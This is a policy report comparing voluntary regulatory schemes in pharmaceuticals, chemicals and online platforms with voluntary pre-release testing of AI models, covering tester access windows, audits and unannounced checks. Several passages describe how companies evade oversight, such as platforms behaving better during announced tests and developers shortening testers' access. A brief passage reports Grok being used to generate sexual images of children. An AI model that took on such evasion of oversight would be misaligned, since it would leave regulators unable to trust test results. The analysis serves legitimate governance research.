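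The FDA sent companies 338 written requests between 1997 and November 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). Companies responded to 44% of them, or about 149. In 91% of those cases, about 135, they did the studies and got their six months. The studies led to 118 changes to labels. That was far more than the 1994 approach had achieved, but it still amounted to only 35% of the drugs the FDA had asked about. (Some of the requests may have been too recent for an answer.)

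The value of this reward depends on a drug's total sales, which may have little to do with how many children need it. Suppose the studies cost $15 million. If the drug sells $1 billion a year, six more months without competition protect up to $500 million of sales, so the company will almost certainly run the studies. If it sells $20 million a year, the extra months protect at most $10 million, so the company probably won't run them, even if more children take this drug than the first. If competitors already sell their own versions, the company gains nothing from the reward.

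The results fit this reasoning. A 2001 report to Congress found gaps in label information and too little attention to certain important types of drug and age groups, according to the FDA's *The Pediatric Exclusivity Provision*. In 2002 Congress set up a way to refer drugs to the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, if their patents had expired or their makers had declined the FDA's request. By the 2007 count, the referrals had produced no new labels.

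The FDA had already tried to fill the gap with a rule. From 1998 it required companies to submit data on children with all new drug applications, and it claimed the power to order studies of drugs already on sale. A federal court struck the rule down in 2002, and in 2003 Congress made testing a legal requirement by passing the Pediatric Research Equity Act.

It is hard to tell how many studies the rule and the law each added. The figures above count only studies that earned the reward, and some companies might have run those studies anyway because they faced a legal duty or expected one. The FDA attributes significant progress in the number, timeliness and completion of children's studies to the combination of the reward and the 2003 law.

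Congress made both the duty and the reward permanent in 2012. This makes sense because each covers some of the other's gaps. The duty applies to a new drug even if it will never sell well, while the reward can pay for studies of an older drug that no longer needs to go through approval.

### The British code on marketing medicines

British drug companies regulate their own marketing through a code written by their trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). A separate body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), handles complaints and audits companies. Its appeal board can publicly reprimand a company and report it to the ABPI's board, which can suspend the company's membership.

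The best-known recent case involved training courses on LinkedIn sponsored by Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Saxenda. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group* reports that the appeal board called the courses a "large-scale Saxenda promotional campaign" that the company had knowingly paid for and disguised. According to the PMCPA's case report (2025), the company's breaches included failing to disclose its sponsorship at the outset, in all the papers for the meetings.

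The appeal board publicly reprimanded the company, citing the possible effect on patient safety. After an audit, the ABPI suspended the company for two years in March 2023 and ordered further audits. In April 2024 the association's board acknowledged progress but still had serious concerns. It restored the company's full membership in March 2025, and the ABPI said the company had made "clear, significant, and sustained improvements".

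Novo Nordisk lost its place in all of the ABPI's groups, including the board, and its access to the association's information and briefings. It could still sell its medicines, because the ABPI does not license them. For a large drug company, the publicity and repeated audits were probably worse than losing membership.

The ABPI said Novo Nordisk remained subject to the code and to the PMCPA's jurisdiction during its suspension. AI testing has no such arrangement. If CAISI or AISI ended an agreement to punish a developer, it would lose access to that developer's models. An agreement modelled on the British code would let an institute withdraw benefits, such as early access to government customers, while still requiring the developer to submit its models.

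Novo Nordisk was only the eighth company the ABPI had suspended in 40 years, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension*. That could mean that companies mostly follow the code or that the association rarely uses its strongest penalty. The case shows that an industry body will sometimes punish a powerful member, but the suspension depended on someone being able to see the breach. The courses were public, whereas outsiders usually can't see how long a government tester had access to an AI model.

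### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, required all its members to adopt Responsible Care.

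*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. A member of the industry association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to work on reducing its waste but chose how much to cut and where, so it could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form.

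King and Lenox examined whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

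King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions so that more hazardous chemicals counted for more. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's weighted emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

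In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, but that test could only detect changes at the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

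The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. An association could truthfully have advertised that fall, even though companies outside the programme were improving at least as fast. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, but gives no figure for other companies, so readers cannot tell whether members improved faster.

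### A second study with a better comparison

The effect of a voluntary programme is hard to measure because companies choose whether to join. The programme will look less effective than it is if companies with persistent pollution problems join to get help, and more effective than it is if companies that were about to clean up anyway join for the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains their method using Dow Chemical as an example. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do much of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing about Louisiana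 has changed. The researchers could estimate the effect of membership itself by studying many plants like the one in Louisiana.

The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a similar plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of average reductions.

The estimate depends on the assumption that a clean-up at a plant in New Jersey doesn't directly affect a plant in Louisiana. That assumption would fail if Dow used what it learned at one plant to clean up the other. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this statistically, but such tests can't rule the problem out. Still, sharing know-how like this would tend to make membership look cleaner, and they found the opposite.

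To explain why joining a safety programme would make a plant dirtier, King and Lenox suggest that membership can work as a "smoke screen". Campaigners and officials see that a company has signed up to the industry's code and put pressure on other companies instead. The company can then spend less on pollution control without anyone noticing.

Over the same period, membership seems to have reduced accidents at chemical plants, although estimates of how much vary widely. It probably did more to reduce accidents than emissions because an explosion wrecks the company's own factory, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. In AI testing, developers have similarly been quick to fix security flaws that would have embarrassed them, but asking them to delay a launch for the public's benefit is more like asking a chemical company to cut emissions.

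### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the programme had lost much of its purpose. Laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Some companies had begun to distance themselves from it. The association responded by requiring every member to pass an audit by an independent, accredited firm. Certification began in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits and must renew their certification every three years.

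Critics had wanted this reform, but it made no measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

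The explanation may be that the audits did not require emissions to fall to any particular level. Auditors visited headquarters and plants to confirm that a company had a system for setting and tracking environmental goals, so a plant with high emissions could still pass.

Some audits of management systems do seem to work. Responsible Care based its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001 cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But those plants had chosen certification, whereas the chemical association required it of every member, including reluctant ones. Audits may therefore help mainly companies that already want to improve.

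### Two government requests for chemical data

Responsible Care was meant to improve how companies behaved. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran schemes in which it asked companies for test results, so these schemes are the closest match to AI testing.

The EPA asked because it found it so hard to give orders. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, it could require a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made so much of it that many people might be exposed. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. In practice the agency needed evidence about a chemical before it could order the tests that would produce the evidence. It had used this power on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979, according to GAO's *Chemical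 Regulation* (2006). (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

**The High Production Volume Challenge** began in 1998 and covered chemicals made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. The EPA asked companies to "sponsor" their chemicals, which meant gathering a basic set of hazard information, filling any gaps and letting the agency publish the results. Final data were due by the end of 2004.

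Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, reviewed the data companies had submitted by July 2007. Denison worked for Environmental Defense, a campaign group that had helped the EPA and the industry launch the scheme, and so had some reason to want it to succeed. Companies had sponsored 1,899 of the 2,164 eligible chemicals, or 88%. But two and a half years after the deadline, they had submitted final data for only 51% of the sponsored chemicals and had not made even a first submission for 20%.

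EPA's *Basic Information* page on the scheme calls it a success and puts the number of sponsored chemicals at more than 2,200. That total includes 373 chemicals that were not on the original list. Companies also released more than 8,100 previously unpublished studies. This was a real gain, and the agency could hardly have obtained so many through orders.

Quality was also a problem. Companies proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required items of data. For most of the rest, they relied on old studies or estimated a chemical's hazards from those of similar chemicals. These methods can be scientifically sound, and they spare laboratory animals. But of the first submissions that the EPA or Environmental Defense reviewed, one or both thought that 83% clearly needed or might need more testing than the company proposed. They also disputed nearly half of the proposals to treat a group of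 chemicals as similar. Companies later corrected many of these problems, though nobody could require them to.

The EPA had said that it would order tests of the 265 chemicals that no company sponsored, known as orphans. It proposed a rule for 37 chemicals in December 2000, but the final rule, issued in March 2006, covered only 17, and the agency later dropped one more. The rule for the last 45 was still only a proposal in January 2012, more than 13 years after the scheme began, when *No orphan left behind* (Denison and Tracy, 2012) commented on it. A company that refused to take part in 1998 therefore faced little risk, for years, of being ordered to test its chemicals.

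The Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program was much smaller and did worse. The EPA picked 23 chemicals that scientists had found in human tissue, food, water or air, and asked companies for enough data to judge the risk to children. By June 2001 companies had agreed to sponsor 20 of them. Testing had three tiers, each more detailed than the last. After each tier, outside experts reviewed the data, the EPA decided whether it needed more, and the sponsor chose whether to continue.

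Ten years later the EPA had enough data on six chemicals, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011). The other 14 dropped out or stalled at different points:

| What happened | Sponsored chemicals |
|---|---|
| Sponsor never sent the first tier of data | 5 |
| EPA asked for more tests and the sponsor did not provide them | 7 |
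| EPA never decided whether it needed more | 2 |
| EPA got all the data it needed | 6 |

Companies were only partly to blame. The EPA told its inspectors that the first five sponsors had backed out because the agency stopped paying for the expert reviews and expected companies to do so. The agency also took almost three years to decide what more it needed on one flame retardant. Three of the seven chemicals in the second row were flame retardants whose makers stopped selling them or promised to stop, which protects children better than a test would.

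The remaining four chemicals in that row, which include benzene and toluene, are the most worrying. Their sponsors took part until the first results showed that the EPA needed deeper tests, then declined to continue. They had agreed to only one tier at a time, so they broke no promise. The EPA had reserved the right to order tests of chemicals that nobody sponsored, but it never did so. It also never assessed the risk to children from the six chemicals for which it had enough data.

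The two schemes had almost the same sign-up rate:

| | High Production Volume Challenge | Children's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible chemicals | 2,164 | 23 |
| Sponsored | 1,899 (88%) | 20 (87%) |
| Sponsored chemicals with final or sufficient data | 959 (51%), by July 2007 | 6 (30%), by 2011 |
| Chemicals without a sponsor | 265 | 3 |
| Unsponsored chemicals under a test order | 16, by July 2007 | 0 |

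The completion figures measure slightly different things. In the first scheme a company decided for itself when its data were complete, while in the second the EPA decided. (The three chemicals without a sponsor in the children's programme were a pesticide, which the act didn't cover, and two that companies no longer made.)

Companies sponsored nearly nine in ten chemicals in each scheme, so a high sign-up rate is weak evidence that they will finish the work. CAISI's public record consists mostly of signed agreements and a count of evaluations, which doesn't show how many evaluations gave testers the access and time they wanted. The children's programme also suggests that trouble may come when testing becomes more demanding. Under AISI's 2024 plan, testing moved from light to elevated when early results were worrying, and a developer that has agreed only to "testing" can stop cooperating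 at that point.

### A reward for AI testing

The six-month extension for children's studies worked as well as it did because the government controlled something valuable and gave it only for completed studies. An agency could copy that design by, for example, making a model eligible for the trusted-partner scheme in Trump's June order only after CAISI had held a version without safeguards for three weeks. The model would qualify whatever the test found, so the developer would have less reason to limit what the testers saw. An officer who thought the model too dangerous could still refuse it on other grounds.

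Another six months without competition is worth a lot for a drug, which can earn money for many years, but the same reward wouldn't work for AI models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so protecting any of them from copies for six months would have been worth little by the end. A reward for AI testing has to arrive within weeks of the launch.

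Early access to government customers would be a weak incentive for developers that let anyone download their models for free, just as the extension is a weak incentive for makers of drugs with no patent left. Officials would need something else for these developers.

### A legal threat that officials can use

The EPA had legal power over orphan chemicals throughout, but companies could see how rarely it used that power. Seven years after the first report, a second GAO *Chemical Regulation* document found that the EPA could still take three to five years to finish a testing rule, and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to do the tests. A threat that takes at least five years to carry out is slow even for chemicals and would be useless for AI models.

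The Toxic Substances Control Act is also a warning against making a law's coverage depend on test results. Under Trump's June order, officials usually have to test a model to find out whether it exceeds the hacking threshold. This causes little trouble while testing is voluntary, but if Congress made testing compulsory only for models above such a threshold, a developer could refuse the test that would show whether the law applied. The EU avoids this problem by basing its threshold on the amount of computing used to train a model, which the developer knows before anyone tests it. Training compute is a cruder measure of danger, but officials can argue that a model probably exceeds the threshold without the developer's cooperation.

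### Checking results as well as procedures

The external audits that companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 could fail as certification did in Responsible Care. If the auditors only confirm that a company has a monitoring team and a reporting line to the board, they will be doing what the chemical auditors did. Under the accord, though, auditors are also supposed to assess the controls themselves, and a good auditor might attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. It will not be clear which kind of audit the companies have bought until some results are public.

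CAISI and AISI test the model itself, which is more like measuring a chemical plant's emissions. In this respect, AI testing is already better than Responsible Care was, even after 2005.

Public data on AI testing is much worse than the data on chemical plants. A law required every sizeable plant, member or not, to report its emissions each year, and without that law researchers could not have shown that Responsible Care wasn't cutting pollution. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and for now AI is one of them. No public list shows which models had a full test, a short one or none, so nobody outside the institutes and the companies can compare the groups. Until such a list exists, supporters and critics of voluntary testing will both have to argue from a few cases that the companies or journalists chose to describe.

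### Where the comparison breaks down

Benzene is the same substance today as it was in 2001, so the first test data on it, though three years late, are still useful for as long as people breathe it. An AI developer may replace its model within three months, so late results mostly describe a product that customers are leaving. Delay is therefore more harmful in AI testing than in either of the EPA's schemes. It is also easier for a reluctant developer, who can achieve with a few weeks of slow negotiation what took chemical companies years.

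Chemical companies also had agreed test methods. The High Production Volume Challenge used a set of basic tests that governments had settled on internationally about ten years before it began, so everyone could see when a company left one out. AI testers have no such list, so a developer and an institute can disagree in good faith about whether a test was complete. But an agreed list can go out of date. By 2007 the chemical tests did not cover newer concerns such as damage to hormone systems, and a fixed set of AI tests would probably be outdated within months.

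However, AI developers are likely to repeat one habit of the chemical companies, which avoided a great deal of testing by arguing that a new substance resembled one they had already studied. Reviewers rejected or questioned that argument almost half the time. The EU's code of practice lets developers skip outside evaluation for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. Some exemption of this kind is sensible because many updates are minor, but developers alone should not decide what counts as similar.

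AI also has far fewer companies to monitor, which favours a voluntary scheme. Responsible Care had well over 100 members in an industry of about 1,500 companies, and a small polluter could easily go unnoticed. There are perhaps five frontier AI developers. King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulating body for American nuclear plants that the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had far fewer members than Responsible Care and the backing of a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its own findings on a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

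Like nuclear power, AI involves a small group of companies, but it has no comparable regulator, at least in Britain and the United States. Nuclear operators also had less to lose by cooperating, because regulation limited competition between them. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs had little reason to fear losing customers to a rival.

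## Voluntary codes in online safety

Online platforms offer the clearest cases of a company leaving a voluntary code. Twitter, now called X, left the European Union's code on disinformation in May 2023, and an Australian industry body expelled it from a similar code that November. The EU had a law about to take effect that addressed many of the same issues, while Australia had no such law pending. The comparison is useful because it involves the same company in the same year, though X had just changed owners and may not be typical.

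### The EU disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising companies signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. They promised to cut off advertising revenue to people who spread disinformation, label political adverts, close fake accounts, and help users and researchers. Each company reported on its own progress. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the reports with help from national media regulators.

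The Commission thought the first year had made platforms more accountable. It also found shortcomings, which the European Commission's *Disinformation* (2020) attributes mainly to "the Code's self-regulatory nature". Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation* lists some, including the lack of performance indicators and shared definitions. For example, a platform could report closing a million fake accounts, and nobody could tell what share of the total that was.

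Statewatch's *Assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* reports that the media regulators wanted more openness about what companies were doing, more specific measures and more signatories, and suggested that a legal backstop might be necessary. In *Cracking the Code*, Colliver examined the 2019 European elections and found real progress on the transparency of political adverts, but thought the lack of enforcement had badly limited the code's effect. A study funded by the Commission was more favourable, concluding that the code had "produced positive results".

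A stronger version followed in 2022. Its 34 signatories had six months to implement it, according to JURIST's *Twitter pulls out of EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023). It contained 128 specific measures, and companies now had to report figures. These included how much advertising revenue they had stopped from reaching spreaders of disinformation and how many political adverts they had accepted or rejected, as PYMNTS's *EU’s Breton says Twitter cannot hide from EU regulation* explains. The revision addressed the complaint about vagueness but gave no one the power to punish a company that broke its promises.

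### Twitter's withdrawal and the fine on X

Twitter had signed the new code before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. In February 2023 it was the only major platform that failed to send the Commission a complete report. Its report was short of data and contained no commitment to support fact-checkers, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023).

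Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, announced on 26 May that Twitter had left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote (Hendrix, 2023, *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*). Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, said that the code "remains strong" and planned to meet the other signatories in June. The Commission could do nothing else about the withdrawal itself, because any signatory was free to leave.

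Breton was relying on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and they began for Twitter on 25 August 2023, three months after it left the code. A platform of this size must assess the risks its service creates for society, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also keep a public archive of its adverts and give researchers access to public data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

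The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. This was the first time it had found a company in breach of the act, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. It penalised X for three things:

- selling blue checkmarks in a way that misled users and exposed them to scams;
- keeping an advertising archive that was unreliable and hard to search;
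- obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data.

The Commission did not fine X for leaving the code. X could have committed all three breaches as a signatory, and the Commission could have imposed the same fine. But the second and third breaches involved legal duties similar to the code's commitments on advertising transparency and helping researchers, so X was still bound by part of what it had abandoned. The act doesn't require platforms to work with fact-checkers, so that commitment lapsed when X left.

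The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted corrective measures from X on 15 July 2026. This was more than three years after Twitter left the code.

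X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case. The Commission replied that it was enforcing its laws objectively and had a solid case. If the EU fined an American AI developer under the AI Act, the developer could reasonably hope for the same help from the US government.

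Legal enforcement did not make the process much more open either. The Commission never published its decision on X. The public can read it only because Republicans on a US House committee released it in January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

### What platforms dropped when the code gained legal weight

In February 2025 the Commission agreed to bring the disinformation code under the act from 1 July. Joining is still voluntary, but a very large platform that fully follows the code can now cite its compliance as evidence that it is reducing risks as the law requires. Its annual auditors must also check whether it keeps the commitments it has signed, according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice*.

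The platforms responded by cutting the number of measures they had signed up to by 31% in early 2025, according to *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* by Democracy Reporting International, a group that promotes democracy. Google and Microsoft dropped all the measures on fact-checking, and Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped all those on political advertising. Microsoft argued that the fact-checking measures were not proportionate. The group considered the companies' reasons vague or insufficient, although a platform that carries no political adverts has a fair reason to drop measures on them.

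Fewer promises need not mean less action, so this may be weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that legal force strengthens a code. Suppose a platform had signed up to 100 measures and carried out 50, then cut its list to 69. If auditors make sure it carries out 60, the public gains ten measures even though the platform dropped 31. If the auditors are lax and the platform carries out only 40, the public loses ten.

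The evidence on which of these happened is mixed. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network complained in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms were officially abandoning commitments they had ignored for years, while still presenting themselves as signatories. Where that is true, the cuts mostly brought the list of commitments closer to what the platforms were already doing.

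The European Digital Media Observatory's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) rated the platforms' work in the first half of 2024. According to PulseZ's *From Promises to PR*, Google was the only company to get a "high" rating for supporting fact-checking. Google then dropped the fact-checking measures, and in June 2025 it announced that it would stop showing fact-checks as snippets in its search results. Fact-checkers who belong to the code said that, as far as they knew, Google had not told the code's task force.

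The approaching legal status may not have caused all of this, because companies were also losing interest in fact-checking for political and commercial reasons. In January 2025 Meta was planning to move from fact-checkers to "community notes" written by users, as X had done in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*.

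The same platforms accepted legal weight for the EU's code on illegal hate speech without such cuts. The Commission brought that code under the act in January 2025, at the signatories' request. X had left the disinformation code but stayed in this one. The hate-speech code requires less of platforms. Its main target is to review at least half of certain notices within 24 hours, and the act already obliges platforms to deal with notices of illegal content. Most disinformation is legal, so a promise to act on it goes further beyond what the law requires.

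This lends some support to the warning that AI developers under a testing law would cut back to the legal minimum.

### Australia's code and the expulsion of X

The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation dates from early 2021, after the country's competition regulator held an inquiry into digital platforms. DIGI, the platforms' industry association, runs it. Even before its expulsion, Twitter was the only large technology company under the code that did not publish how much Australian content it had removed in 2022, according to *Twitter withholding Australian disinformation data* (How, 2023).

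On 26 September 2023 the research group Reset Tech Australia noticed that X had apparently removed the tool that let users report political misinformation. Australians were due to vote on 14 October on the Voice to Parliament, a proposed body to represent Indigenous people. X still had a policy against some kinds of misleading posts about referendums, but users had no way to report breaches. In its *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, Reset Tech Australia says it tried to contact X on 27 September. It then complained to DIGI.

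A complaints subcommittee decided the case. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023), none of its members came from DIGI or the companies in the code. Information Age's *X kicked off misinformation code for serious breach* reports that the subcommittee found X had committed a "serious breach". DIGI removed X from the code on 27 November.

The process took two months, far less than the EU's case against X, but it ended six weeks after the referendum, too late to help voters. Expulsion also released X from the promises it had broken. The British code on marketing medicines avoided this problem, since Novo Nordisk stayed bound by the rules while suspended.

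When X left the industry code, no law took the code's place. The government proposed giving the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, powers to enforce rules on misinformation, but the plan collapsed at the end of 2024. The industry code was then the only instrument in Australia that dealt with misinformation, according to UTS (2025).

The code still had some effect on the companies that stayed. ACMA's *Third report to government on digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements* (2024) records that Google, TikTok and Meta acted on the regulator's earlier feedback and began to report on how they handled AI. A voluntary code can improve the conduct of companies that want to belong to it, but X evidently did not value membership enough to restore the reporting tool.

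### The EU hate-speech code's record

The EU's code on illegal hate speech has the best data of any of these schemes, because outsiders tested whether companies complied with it. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed it in May 2016 and promised to review most notices of hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts that broke the law. For about six weeks in most years, campaign groups and a few public bodies reported posts they considered illegal and recorded what the platforms did. They first posed as ordinary users. If the platform did nothing, they could report the post again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose expertise the platform recognises.

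The Commission published seven rounds of results between 2016 and 2022. Six of them show the trend:

| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

In 2019 Jourová said the results showed that "we did the right thing with this voluntary approach", according to Agence Europe's *Removal of illegal hate content online by Internet giants*. The early improvement was large, and the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) credits the code with contributing to it. But a 2017 German law probably helped too, by threatening large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to deal with illegal posts.

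Performance then fell for two rounds in a row without any platform breaking the code. Since the target was to review a majority of notices within a day, a platform could drop from 90% to 51% and still comply. The averages also obscured large differences between platforms. In the last of these rounds, YouTube removed 90% of reported posts and Twitter removed 45%, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

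The method's biggest weakness was that companies knew roughly when the tests would take place. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, surveyed the groups that did the testing. On average, they rated the exercise 2.7 out of 5 for how well it represented platforms' normal behaviour. One participant said that nobody in the companies' relevant departments took sick leave or holidays during the tests. A Commission official conceded that the companies probably knew the timing, but doubted that it changed their behaviour.

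Some of the groups therefore ran their own checks without warning. *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) describes one that began ten days after the official round ended. YouTube removed 92% of reported posts in the official round but only 37% in the unannounced one. It assessed 64% of notices within 24 hours in the official round and did not respond to any in the unannounced one. The results for other platforms were less dramatic. Facebook's removal rate was the same in both rounds, and TikTok's was higher in the unannounced one. The unannounced check covered only 269 notices across five platforms, so YouTube's low removal rate could partly reflect which posts the groups happened to report.

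A high removal rate isn't always good, either. Platforms sometimes disagree that a post is illegal, and a platform that deleted every reported post would score 100%. Facebook restored 130,000 posts in the first three months of 2019 after users appealed its hate speech decisions.

The Commission held no official testing rounds in 2023 or 2024, while it and the companies revised the code. Testing resumed in November 2025 with a different method, so the results can't be added to the table above. The Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) says the platforms kept their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours.

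The groups' own figures for the same six weeks look worse for YouTube. *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), by INACH, the network that coordinated the testing, reports that Instagram assessed 82% of notices within a day, X 55% and YouTube only 20%. Part of the gap between the groups' figures and the company's may come from what each side counted. INACH relied on whether the platform replied, so it would have missed any notice that YouTube reviewed without telling the sender. All the platforms except X also disputed many cases or classed them as errors, often because the groups seem to have used the wrong reporting channel. Outsiders can at least see and compare both sets of figures.

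### What leaving cost, and how model testing differs

X received some bad publicity for leaving the EU code but lost no money. EU law mainly made leaving less useful, since X still had to give outsiders access to its adverts and data. In Australia, X also received bad publicity, but it escaped the obligations. A law behind a testing agreement would work like the EU law if it required developers to give access to new models whether or not they had signed anything.

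The law would have to work much faster than the DSA did. The Commission fined X two and a half years after the company left the code. A developer could release a dozen or more models in that time at Anthropic's 2026 pace.

Outsiders can also observe a platform much more easily than an unreleased model. Reset Tech Australia could see without permission that a reporting tool had gone, and campaign groups could test YouTube whenever they liked. AISI can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, so a testing law needs a step before release, such as a rule that a developer may not launch a model until a tester confirms that it has had access.

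The EU's experience with Grok, the chatbot built into X, shows why a duty to submit a risk assessment is not enough. The Commission is investigating whether X submitted one before it added Grok's features to the platform, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. It opened the case in January 2026. By then users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and had generated at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. If X skipped the assessment, the Digital Services Act did not prevent it from launching the features.

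AI institutes could still adopt the unannounced check. A developer might give AISI a model with strict filters, then loosen them after launch because customers complained. AISI could open an ordinary account a month later, repeat some of its earlier attacks and compare the results. This would show whether the safeguards had weakened, but not what the model could do without them.

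## Whether short deadlines make testing worse

Critics of voluntary testing often complain that developers rush it. They are making three claims: testers get too little time with a new model, hurried tests are worse, and developers release models that a better test would have led them to delay or change. Few testing times are public, but some of those look very short. There is good evidence that haste can make a test worse, but hardly any about how it affects release decisions. The best data on whether deadlines lead to worse decisions come from American drug regulation, and the regulator disputes them.

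### How long testers get

Test reports rarely state how long the tester had the model, though METR has been more open than most. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the dates of its assessment of the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as 16 February to 16 March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR also tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in a limited window that March.

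These are the cases from 2025 and 2026 in which something is known about the length of the window:

| What testers examined | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, before its September 2026 launch | METR | 10 business days |
| Fable 5's safeguards, before its June 2026 launch | AISI, US officials and private firms | Some weeks, exact length undisclosed |
| Early version of Mythos Preview, March 2026 | METR | A limited window |
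| Internal models of four developers, early 2026 | METR | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, up to GPT-5's release in 2025 | AISI | About 3 months |

AISI had less time with Sonnet 4.5 than its own 2024 timetable allows for even the lightest tests, including checking and reporting. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the 20 that the EU code gives as an example. Two developers told the Future of Life Institute that their longest outside tests lasted two to three weeks, which is also shorter than the EU example.

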